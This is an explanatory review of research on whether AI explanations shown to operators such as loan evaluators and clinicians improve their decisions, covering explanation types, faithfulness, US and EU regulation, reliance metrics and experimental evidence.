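# Does explaining an AI model's reasoning to frontline operators change real-world outcomes?

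## What is explained to operators, and why it is expected to help

Banks, hospitals, police forces and retailers use AI models to advise staff, who then make the decision. A model may estimate the chance that a borrower will default or that a patient will get worse overnight, and the software often shows reasons next to the estimate. The techniques that produce these reasons are called explainable AI. Developers and regulators expect them to improve decisions, because a person who can see the reasons for a model's advice should be better able to notice when the advice is bad.

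A loan evaluator at a bank, for example, might open an application and see a default risk of 18%. The bank normally refuses anything above 15%, so the software suggests a refusal. It also lists reasons below the score: debt payments equal to 45% of the applicant's income, one late payment in the past year, and eight years with the same employer. The evaluator is the operator, the person who receives the model's output at work and decides what to do. The score and the suggested refusal are the recommendation, and the list is the explanation. Granting the loan anyway would be an override. The real-world outcome is whether the borrower then repays, which determines whether the bank earns or loses money.

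### Kinds of explanation

The list of reasons in this example could be a feature attribution, which gives each input (or "feature") a share of the score. Suppose that the average applicant at this bank has a default risk of 10%. The attribution starts from there. The debt payments add 7 percentage points, the late payment adds 4, and the long employment takes off 3:

10 + 7 + 4 − 3 = 18

More generally, attributions of this type break a score f(x) into b + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ, where b is the model's output for some baseline case and φᵢ is the contribution of input i. The choice of baseline matters. If the bank compared this applicant with the borrowers it had accepted, whose average risk might be 6%, the same inputs would have to account for 12 points instead of 8. (Many tools do the sum on a logarithmic scale and convert only the total into a percentage, so the operator often sees bars of different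 lengths and no percentage points.)

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) worked with a neural network that predicts whether a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. It uses 55 measurements, recorded at many points in time. For one patient, the attribution assigned a large share of the predicted risk to the concentration of oxygen the patient was receiving about 26 hours after admission.

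The same researchers also produced a counterfactual explanation, which shows what differences would have changed the prediction. With a slower heart rate, slower breathing, less supplied oxygen and higher blood pressure, the patient would have dropped out of the top 5% of risk. The loan evaluator might be told that the score would fall below 15% if debt payments took up 30% of income.

Some models need no separate explanation because the operator can read the model itself. For example, a bank could use a model that puts the risk at 18% if debt payments exceed 40% of income and the applicant paid late in the past year, 12% if only one of these is true, and 6% otherwise. The evaluator can work out the score by hand. Rules can also describe a single prediction of a model that nobody can read. Brown and colleagues generated a rule with four conditions on a patient's blood lactate, supplied oxygen,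 breathing rate and heart rate. As long as all four held, changes to the other measurements were unlikely to bring the patient out of the top 5%. Although this rule looks similar to the bank's model, it covers only one prediction for one patient and doesn't make the network behind it any simpler.

For images, the usual explanation is a heatmap. When a model flags pneumonia on a chest X-ray, for example, the software colours the pixels that did most to raise the score, such as a patch at the base of the left lung. The radiologist then knows where to look. If the colour is on the metal marker at the edge of the film, the model has relied on the wrong part of the image. But a heatmap shows only location, so the radiologist still has to guess whether the model responded to a shadow's density, its outline or something no human would notice.

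Software can also show similar past cases. The evaluator might see five earlier borrowers with files much like this one, one of whom defaulted, and notice that the four who repaid all had a guarantor, while this applicant has none.

The last type is the narrative explanation, a rationale in ordinary language. A language model usually writes it, as in this example: "The applicant carries heavy debt for their income and recently missed a payment, although stable employment offsets some of the risk." The language model may have made the recommendation itself, or it may only turn another model's attributions into prose. Either way, the text is fluent, which can make it persuasive to an operator whether or not the advice is right.

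### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed. A model that the operator can read directly meets this standard automatically. The other kinds of explanation approximate or reconstruct the computation and can misrepresent it.

Suppose the loan model relies heavily on the applicant's postcode, but the narrative gives debt and a late payment as the reasons. The evaluator checks both, finds them correct and refuses the loan. Careful checking doesn't help here, because the narrative omits the factor that most affected the score. One way to test for this is to change an input and run the model again. If the late payment contributed 4 points, removing it should lower the score by about 4 points, though the effect of one input may depend on the others. If the postcode played no part, changing it should leave the score the same.

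The settings of the explanation method also affect the result, and an operator cannot see this from the screen. Brown and colleagues used one method with default settings for each type of explanation, and they acknowledge that explanations can be sensitive to such choices.

An explanation can be faithful even when the model's recommendation is wrong. It ought to be most valuable then, because it shows the bad reason to someone who can recognise it as bad. Even a faithful attribution describes only how the model uses an input. The 7 points for debt do not mean that paying off the debt would cut this borrower's true chance of default by 7 points.

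### From explanation to outcome

If the loan explanation works as intended, the evaluator reads the list and notices the late payment. A letter in the file shows that the phone company sent that bill by mistake and later withdrew it. Without the late payment, the risk would be about 14%, under the bank's limit. The evaluator overrides the recommendation and grants the loan, and the borrower repays it.

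Several conditions must be met for that to happen. The evaluator must read past the score, which they may not do with forty files to clear before the end of the day. They need information to check the reasons against, such as a letter that was not in the model's input. They also need the authority to override the score and must use it in the right cases, since someone who distrusts one odd-looking item on the list of reasons may reject an accurate score. Finally, the decision has to change the outcome. A nurse may rightly heed an alert but find that the intensive care unit has no free bed.

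An explanation can also change outcomes through persuasion, without anyone checking the recommendation. The list makes the recommendation look well founded, so the evaluator follows it more often, whether it is right or wrong. This can still reduce defaults if the model is more accurate than the evaluator, but the bank could get the same benefit by telling staff to follow the score, and the explanation gives no protection when the model is wrong.

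Researchers can measure the effect of explanations in four ways, listed here from the weakest evidence of real-world benefit to the strongest. The first is stated trust in the model, which evaluators report in a questionnaire. The second is compliance, the share of recommendations that evaluators follow. The third is decision accuracy, which researchers can measure only if they know which decisions were correct, usually because the cases are old ones with known outcomes. The fourth is the real-world outcome, such as the default rate on loans the bank made. A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on the next. Trust can rise while behaviour stays the same, and compliance can rise as readily for wrong advice as for right advice.

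Brown and colleagues' study is thin support for a claim about patients, because nobody in it had to decide on a treatment. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians looked at five synthetic patients and rated, from −2 to +2, whether each explanation had increased their trust in the model's prediction. The average was 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. The participants also ranked the five measurements that they thought pointed most strongly to danger, and after each explanation they changed on average 0.68 of the rankings. So the explanations did affect how the clinicians thought about the patients, at least slightly. But all five patients came from the model's highest-risk group, and an expert clinician had confirmed that they looked high-risk, so the study could not show whether explanations also increase trust in plainly false alarms. The researchers recommend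 that developers prioritize attributions, which is reasonable given what the clinicians liked, but they also cite earlier work in which explanations made decisions worse when the model was wrong.

Most studies of explanations do not measure real-world outcomes. Outcome evidence is scarce even on whether medical AI tools work at all. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports on a review of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. A trial that isolates the effect of an explanation is more demanding still, because it must compare operators who see a recommendation with its reasons against operators who see the same recommendation without them (a black-box recommendation). Comparing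 a tool with no tool mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the recommendation.

Outcomes are also slow to appear and hard to observe. Loans take years to go bad, and applicants the bank refuses never get the chance to repay or default, so the bank cannot directly learn which refusals were mistakes.

### What US and EU rules assume

Regulators have written the expected path into their rules without waiting for this evidence. In the United States, the FDA oversees medical software as a device, but in December 2016 Congress exempted decision support software that meets four criteria. Under the fourth, the developer must intend the software to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that fails this test is regulated as a device.

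The current interpretation is in the FDA's non-binding final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). At a public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials said the agency had issued the guidance on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January, and that the four criteria had not changed.

For such a review, the FDA recommends giving clinicians a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, what data its developers used and how it performed in validation studies. It also recommends including relevant facts about the individual patient and any missing or corrupted inputs. It does not require attributions or any other particular format. Language models can qualify if they sufficiently enable the review.

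The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive tasks meets the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can escape device regulation, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. This position reflects a concern about automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, which the FDA expects to grow under time pressure. The guidance cites a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference to support that expectation. The FDA adds that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether clinicians can carry out the review, but its official Aneesh Deoras said at the March briefing that the agency has no specific recommendations on what kind of testing would demonstrate this.

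The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk. In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 13* requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. *Article 14* requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output.

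The loan evaluator's software would probably count as high-risk, because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The annex also lists several police uses, such as assessing whether a person is likely to offend. It less clearly covers software that forecasts crime by place, which the European Commission puts outside the category for predicting who will become a victim.

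Neither article applies to these systems yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules without changing the wording of either article. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. The rules would otherwise have applied to the Annex III uses from August 2026. A system already in use before its start date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

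Neither the FDA's fourth criterion nor the two EU articles require a developer to show that operators who see an explanation reject more bad advice. The EU text does mention automation bias, but operators who are aware of it may still have too many files to check each one carefully. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, similarly argues that the Act concentrates on what providers must do to make people aware of the bias and does not adequately address system design and the circumstances of use, which also cause it.

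## How to tell better-judged reliance from mere compliance

Suppose a bank adds reasons to its risk scores and finds that evaluators now follow the model more often. To find out whether they now judge the advice better or have only been persuaded, the bank has to count right and wrong decisions. The arithmetic is simple when there are two options, such as granting or refusing a loan.

### Right and wrong decisions

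Let a be the model's accuracy, the share of cases in which its recommendation is right. Operators follow right recommendations at the rate F_r and wrong ones at the rate F_w. With two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision, so the operator and the model together are right in this share of cases:

a·F_r + (1 − a)·(1 − F_w)

The first term is right advice that the operator followed, and the second is wrong advice that the operator overrode.

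The bank could also apply every recommendation automatically, which would give an accuracy of a. Subtracting a from the joint accuracy leaves the operators' contribution:

(1 − a)·(1 − F_w) − a·(1 − F_r)

An override is productive if it rejects wrong advice and harmful if it rejects right advice. Operators improve on the model only if their productive overrides outnumber their harmful ones. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) derive the same condition in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* and show that it is harder to meet when the model is accurate. If the model is right 90% of the time, operators who follow less than 80% of its recommendations cannot beat it, however well they choose which ones to override. They override more than 20% of the advice when only 10% of it is wrong, so more than half of their overrides are harmful.

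In a hypothetical set of 1,000 loan applications, a model is right about 900. Without explanations, evaluators follow 85% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. They make 765 right decisions by following the model and 40 by overriding it, or 805 in total. The table compares this result with three possible effects of an explanation and with the model alone.

| | Recommendations followed | Right advice followed (of 900) | Wrong advice followed (of 100) | Right decisions |
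|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 825 | 765 | 60 | 805 |
| Persuasion: both rates rise by 5 points | 875 | 810 | 65 | 845 |
| Selective reliance: 90% and 40% | 850 | 810 | 40 | 870 |
| 50 switched decisions, model right in 20 | 875 | 785 | 90 | 795 |
| Model alone | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 900 |

Persuasion adds 40 right decisions here, even though the evaluators accept five more wrong recommendations. Selective reliance, which means following advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong, adds 65 with a smaller rise in compliance. In the fourth row, the explanation turns 50 overrides into agreement, as in the second row, but the model is right in only 20 of those cases, so the evaluators gain 20 right decisions and lose 30. Compliance is 87.5% in both rows, so a manager who looked only at compliance would miss the difference.

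### Contested cases

Whether persuasion helps depends on the model's accuracy in contested cases, where the operator would have overridden the model without the explanation. If the explanation switches k of these decisions and the model is right in a share c of those k, the number of right decisions changes by k(2c − 1), which is positive only if c is more than half.

The model's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to c, because operators don't override at random. The evaluators in the example override 175 recommendations, 135 of which are right, so c is 77% across their contested cases. If an explanation switched 50 of these at random, they would gain about 27 right decisions. (The 5-point rise in the table does better than that because 45 of its 50 switches happen to be cases where the model is right.)

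A more expert team might override the same model only 60 times and be right in 40 of those cases. It would make 920 right decisions, more than the model. For this team c is only a third, so persuading it to give up 50 overrides at random would reduce its right decisions by about 17. In general, indiscriminate persuasion helps only operators whose overrides do more harm than good. It leads to worse decisions by operators whose overrides are useful, and a bank would most want to keep those operators as a check on the model.

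Some evidence suggests that advice moves people most when it contradicts them. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (DGP means "data-generating process"), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. Participants gave a probability, saw an AI recommendation without an explanation, and could then revise their answer. They barely changed their answers when the recommendation confirmed a firm belief. When it contradicted one, they changed their answers more than people who had been unsure did, whether the AI was right or wrong. The study measured shifts in probability rather than overrides, and someone with a firm belief has more room to move toward the opposite answer. Still, the result suggests that a recommendation strongly influences people who disagree with it, even without an explanation.

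### When one kind of mistake costs more

So far every mistake has counted the same, but a borrower who defaults may cost a bank far more than it would have earned from one who repaid. For a model that predicts defaults, refusing someone who would have repaid is a false positive, and lending to someone who then defaults is a false negative.

Suppose the bank earns 1,000 euros on a loan that is repaid and loses 10,000 on one that defaults. In the persuasion row of the table, assume all 50 switched decisions are applications the model recommended granting and the evaluator would have refused. The 45 good loans earn 45,000 euros and the five bad ones lose 50,000. The evaluators make 40 more correct decisions, but the bank is 5,000 euros worse off. With these costs, persuading evaluators to grant contested loans makes money only if the model is right about more than 10 in 11 of them.

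Schoeffer and colleagues also suggest replacing accuracy with an F-score, a standard measure that can weight two kinds of error differently, here following wrong advice and overriding right advice. That doesn't quite solve the bank's problem, since following wrong advice can mean either a bad loan or a lost customer. Putting a value on each outcome and adding up the values is more direct.

### What trust surveys and acceptance rates leave out

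Many studies measure none of this and instead ask operators whether they trust the model. Lee and See explained why asking about trust is not enough in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people work with automated systems such as autopilots and factory controllers. They define trust as an attitude, roughly the belief that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour that depends on trust but also on workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the system, so an operator can trust a tool and still not have time to use it.

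Lee and See use the terms misuse and disuse for the two ways reliance goes wrong. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty misused a faulty navigation system when they let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Avoiding both requires trust that matches what the system can do, and Lee and See distinguish three aspects of this match. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the system's capability. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular parts or functions of the system. If the loan model is right nine times in ten, an evaluator who believes this is well calibrated on average. But if they believe it equally about every file, their trust has no resolution and does not help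 them decide which recommendations to override. A survey that asks only about overall trust would miss this problem.

Stated attitudes also predict behaviour only moderately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the system less, so a low trust score could come from operators who are checking the advice, which is what designers hope explanations will encourage.

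Acceptance rates measure how often people follow advice, but the same rate can go with 845 right decisions or 795, as the table shows. Accuracy alone doesn't show how people used the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two explanations both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. One cuts compliance from 50% to 30% and makes the remaining reliance as selective as possible. The other raises compliance to 90%, and the only advice people still override is correct.

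Compliance rate and joint accuracy are much more useful together. When a decision has two options, these measures and the model's own accuracy are enough to calculate how often people followed or overrode right and wrong advice. Schoeffer and colleagues did this for a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which the model was right about 67% of the time. Their figures imply that participants who saw ordinary, non-interactive explanations followed about 85% of the right advice and 87% of the wrong advice, so they complied readily but showed no sign of being selective.

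### Experiments with right and wrong advice

An experiment can separate better-judged reliance from mere compliance if researchers use cases with known answers, include some that the model gets wrong, and randomly assign which operators see explanations. They can then compare how often operators in each group follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong. If explanations simply make operators more compliant, both rates rise, whereas if they make reliance more selective, the gap between the rates widens.

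*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 240 people who had experience buying or evaluating used cars but were not professional dealers or appraisers. Each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had decided the correct answers, and the researchers selected the cars so that the AI's advice was right for 75% of them. Some participants saw only the advice, and others also saw a short explanation written by the language model that gave the advice.

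Explanations increased the share of right advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they followed went from 60.0% to 62.3%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Participants decided correctly about 3 percentage points more often with explanations, but the researchers found no sign that they had become better at telling right advice from wrong. They had mostly become more willing to agree with a model that was usually right. Each person saw only about four wrong recommendations, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in how well people distinguished right and wrong advice.

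Such persuasion paid off because, at 75% model accuracy, a one-point rise in F_r adds three times as much to joint accuracy as a one-point rise in F_w subtracts. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the ratio is nine to one. An explanation can therefore make operators noticeably worse at catching errors and still improve their overall results, as long as it also makes them follow more of the right advice. Even so, no group in the experiment reached the 75% that the model achieved alone. Across all groups, participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%.

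Mishra and colleagues also tested a second kind of disclosure, in which some participants saw the overall advice alongside two separate AI assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. The researchers made agreement between the two uninformative by keeping the overall advice right 75% of the time whether they agreed or not. Seeing the assessments agree still made people follow the advice more, while seeing them conflict made no difference. The display mostly persuaded people to follow the advice whether it was right or wrong, since it raised the following of right advice by about 5 points and cut productive overrides from 41.9% of the wrong advice to 35.8%.

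### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers usually call the desired behaviour appropriate reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition, which is agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. But if every agreement counts, an operator who had already reached the right answer gets credit for following advice that changed nothing.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) address this by asking people for a decision before and after they see the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first switch to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first keep their answer after receiving wrong advice. Both should be as close to 100% as possible. Cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start don't count.

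Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw which words had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlighted words and 38.9% with them. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without them and 69.5% with them, not a statistically significant difference. The researchers conclude that the explanations did more than increase compliance, because compliance alone would have lowered self-reliance as well.

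That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the data support. Given the reported uncertainty, the true effect on self-reliance could range from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 10, and a fall of that size would cancel the gain in selectivity. The researchers also picked the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong, although the model was normally 86% accurate. This was a sensible way to get enough errors to study, but it makes the participants' overall accuracy a poor guide to how they would do with the model in ordinary use. Predicting that would require weighting the two measures by how often each kind of disagreement occurs in ordinary use.

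The same result can also look like both too much reliance and too little. The evaluators in the loan example do worse than the model, which suggests that they should follow it more, but they also accept 60 wrong recommendations, which suggests that they should follow it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, resolve this by comparing operators with an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case, the operator's first judgement and the model's recommendation. The ideal decision-maker knows how likely the judgement and the recommendation are to be right given that information, and picks the better one. The ideal decision-maker's score is the benchmark. The baseline is the score from always following the model or always following the operator, whichever is higher.

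For example, suppose that an evaluator's first judgement differs from the model's in 200 of 1,000 files. In the other 800 they agree, and they are both right in 760. The disputed files come in two recognisable types:

- In 120 files with ordinary salaries, the model is right 110 times and the evaluator 10 times.
- In 80 files from self-employed applicants, the model is right 30 times and the evaluator 50 times.

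Always following the model gives 900 correct decisions, which is the baseline. The ideal decision-maker follows the model on salaries and the evaluator on self-employment, which gives 760 + 110 + 50 = 920.

A real evaluator might also follow the model in 120 of the 200 disputes but choose them at random. Their rate of reliance would be right, but they would make about 868 right decisions, 52 fewer than the benchmark, because they followed the model on the wrong files. Guo and colleagues call this shortfall discrimination loss. They use reliance loss for what an operator loses by following the model too often or too rarely, even with the best possible choice of cases at that rate. Both losses are measured in payoffs, so the method can handle a default that costs ten times as much as a lost customer.

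This distinction changes how one reads earlier experiments. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly improve performance on law school admission questions, and they suspected that people had relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did rely on it slightly too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. These participants needed help recognising the questions on which the AI was likely to fail, and telling them to be more sceptical in general would have done little good.

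In theory, an explanation gives an ideal decision-maker no new information, because it is derived from the case and the recommendation, which they already have. Any benefit must come from helping real people use information they would otherwise overlook or misread. In some experiments, explanations have little room to help. In Lai and Tan's 2019 study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even ideal use of their judgement would have added almost nothing.

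Researchers have not settled on one of these measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments published since 2018. Ten judged reliance by whether the final decision was right given the AI's advice, and ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two looked at how much the technology dominates people's decisions, for better or worse. Sixteen of the 22 reported accuracy, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that rates of agreement and switching cannot show whether the reliance was appropriate.

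Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, which is the more serious problem for anyone interested in nurses or loan evaluators. Seven used a simulated AI. Most of the studies measured a single session, so they provide little evidence about what an operator does after months of seeing the same model succeed and fail.

### Problems of inference at work

These methods are harder to apply in a real bank or hospital. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many workplaces have no first judgement to compare with, because staff see the recommendation from the start. Asking staff for a first judgement can also change how they behave. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on predicting re-arrest and found that people who made their own prediction first relied on the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing when to rely on it.

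Another obstacle is that the bank never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. It can check overrides in which the evaluator granted a loan that the model recommended refusing, but not those in which the evaluator refused a loan that the model recommended granting. It also cannot check cases in which the evaluator agreed with the model's recommendation to refuse. The bank therefore cannot calculate F_r and F_w for all its applicants. Hospitals face a related problem, because when a nurse acts on an alert and the patient stays well, the alert may have been a false alarm or the treatment may have worked.

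The default rate on granted loans is easy to observe, but a lower rate does not always mean the bank is better off. Suppose the bank randomly assigns similar applications to two groups of evaluators. The group without explanations grants 800 of 1,000 loans, and 64 of those (8%) default. The group with explanations grants 700 of 1,000, and 49 (7%) default. The explanations prevent 15 defaults but also lead evaluators to reject 85 people who would have repaid. If a default costs 10,000 euros and a good loan earns 1,000, the bank gains 65,000 euros from the explanations. If a default costs only 5,000, the bank loses 10,000.

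Random assignment lets the bank compare total profit per application, counting each refusal as zero, even though nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid. But the bank still can't tell whether the evaluators became more selective or just more cautious. To find out, it would have to grant some loans that it would normally refuse, preferably chosen at random, and see whether they are repaid. That is expensive, and a similar test may be unacceptable in settings where a mistake could injure someone.

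Organisations rarely introduce explanations without making other changes at the same time. A hospital might add them to its alerts in the same month that it trains nurses to use the tool and starts requiring a written reason for every override. If fewer patients then die, any of the three changes could be responsible, or staff may simply be giving the model more attention. A comparison with the previous year cannot separate these causes, so the hospital would need a second ward with the same recommendations, training and rules but no explanations.

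The used-car experiment suggests how large the error could be. Participants made the right decision 61.8% of the time when they saw only the overall advice, and 66.9% of the time when they also saw the written explanation and the separate assessments. A company that introduced both features together might have credited the explanation with the whole 5.1-point increase. Mishra and colleagues also tested each feature alone, and found that adding just the explanation to the overall advice raised the figure by only 2.1 points.

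## Whether operators read explanations and use them to check the advice

The used-car experiment tested one kind of explanation on one task, and another task might give a different result. Researchers therefore combine many experiments in meta-analyses, which convert each result to a common scale. That scale is usually Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by how much individual scores vary. By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

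Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI support outperformed people working alone (g = 0.64) but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison, and the researchers suggested that their field might emphasize them less. This result is now mostly of historical interest, because few of the experiments used generative AI. It also comes from comparing different experiments, and those with explanations may have used harder tasks or weaker models, which could hide a real benefit.

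*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) provides a more direct comparison (XAI is short for explainable AI). It reviews 27 articles and compares people who saw AI advice with an explanation to people who saw AI advice alone, with 7,706 participants in total. On average, explanations improved task performance only slightly. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true average may be even smaller. The type of explanation (feature attribution, counterfactual or similar cases) made no significant difference.

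In October 2026 the team behind the 2024 meta-analysis published a successor on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers and uses AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. This time, experiments with explanations showed larger improvements over people working alone than experiments without them (p = 0.002). The researchers call this analysis exploratory because they tested many overlapping features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. The measure also can't distinguish between people judging the AI's advice better and people being persuaded to follow it. Persuasion also raises scores when the AI is better at the task than the person.

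In some experiments, explanations did not improve accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of the questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so they would have done much better by copying its answers. Their confidence still rose over the three stages.

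Explanations may do little in the laboratory partly because participants rarely find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. Participants who had explanations but no such feedback clearly did worse than the better of human or AI working alone (g = −0.31). Those who had both tended to do better (g = 0.30, though the range of uncertainty includes zero). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

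This makes sense if people need practice to learn which reasons tend to accompany bad advice. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, and the favourable estimate rests on only 24 results. If the pattern holds, explanations should help operators who quickly learn how a case turned out more than they help loan evaluators, who may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults.

### Attention

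An explanation can expose bad advice only if the operator reads it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) compared several explanation formats and found that many participants had barely looked at any of them. The 283 participants came from Prolific, a website for paid studies. They judged whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, based on grades, family background and unpaid tuition. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. One group saw only the suggestion, and the others also saw a feature attribution, either as coloured highlighting in the student's data, a bar chart or text.

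In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who saw that explanation did not follow it. This figure probably overstates how many people ignored the explanation, because some may have read the instruction and decided not to follow it. It appeared in the easiest task, where everyone's first answer was correct and the AI agreed with it.

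Agreement reduced attention in the other tasks too. When the AI's suggestion matched their first answer, participants took about half as long over their final decision. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it means people miss the mistakes they share with the AI. In the earlier example of 1,000 loan files, the evaluator and the model agreed on 800 and were both wrong about 40 of them. The explanation might reveal some of those 40 errors, but only if the evaluator still reads it after seeing that the model agrees.

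Longer reading did not make people more discerning either. Participants with text explanations took about four times as long over their final decision as those with no explanation, and when the AI disagreed with them, their odds of switching to its answer were 6.5 times as high. Those who read the text and had no experience of AI switched in 76.7% of cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right, and in 73.3% of cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong. For text readers with AI experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. These subgroups are small, since only 74 people saw the text, but the novices apparently read the explanations and were persuaded almost regardless of whether the advice was correct.

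Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, used eye-tracking glasses to see what people stop looking at when they are given explanations, which reading time doesn't show. The participants were 16 hospital staff, including 12 ward managers or assistant managers who plan shifts as part of their job. Each person accepted or declined each of six suggested changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse the day off. They did this once with only the suggestions and once with a brief reason under each, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

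With the reasons on screen, the median share of viewing time participants spent on the suggestions and reasons rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share they spent on the shift plan itself fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. They accepted nearly the same number of the six suggestions without reasons (4.44) as with them (4.50), and their confidence in their decisions was also nearly the same.

Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that participants had less need to check the suggestions against the plan when they were given reasons. That could be a loss, because a manager who looks at the plan may notice that a change leaves inexperienced nurses alone on a night shift, while "reduction of overstaffing" only gives the purpose of the change. The researchers did not score the suggestions as right or wrong, so the experiment can't show whether checking became more efficient or just less thorough. Some of the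 change in viewing time was probably inevitable, since the version with reasons had more text to read. With 16 participants, the experiment could have detected only a large effect on acceptance.

### Deliberate avoidance

People may also avoid an explanation because they would rather not know what it says. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) tested this with participants who acted as loan officers for a private US lender. They decided whether the lender should approve interest-free loans of $10,000 each for two unemployed borrowers or for only one of them. An AI had classified one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. The loans were real, and the lender would carry out a participant's decision if it was selected in a random draw.

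Chan randomly assigned participants to one of two bonus schemes. One group received a fixed 50 cents and the other received a dollar that depended on repayment, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the research. Many participants could choose whether to see the AI's risk ratings, its explanation or both. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% chose to see the ratings but only about 45% chose to see the explanation.

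The repayment bonus made people more eager to see the ratings and less willing to see the explanation. Altiorem puts the difference in avoidance at 8.8 percentage points, while the Harvard Business School AI Institute gives about 10 points for a condition that drew attention to auditing the model for fairness. The difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail (in the study's registration, whether their phone number was odd or even). It also faded when Chan described the explanations as purely financial. These participants seem to have avoided the explanations because they didn't want to learn that the profitable choice might also be discriminatory, not simply because they disliked extra reading.

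The explanations did change decisions when people saw them. If an explanation revealed that the AI had penalised a borrower for being non-white or female, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to reject its advice and treat the borrowers equally. This was a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy did not account for the change, so most of them probably objected to how the AI had reached its prediction rather than concluding that the prediction was wrong. These overrides look harmful if the bank counts only repayment, because the AI had recommended the more profitable choice, but they may be productive if it also counts equal treatment.

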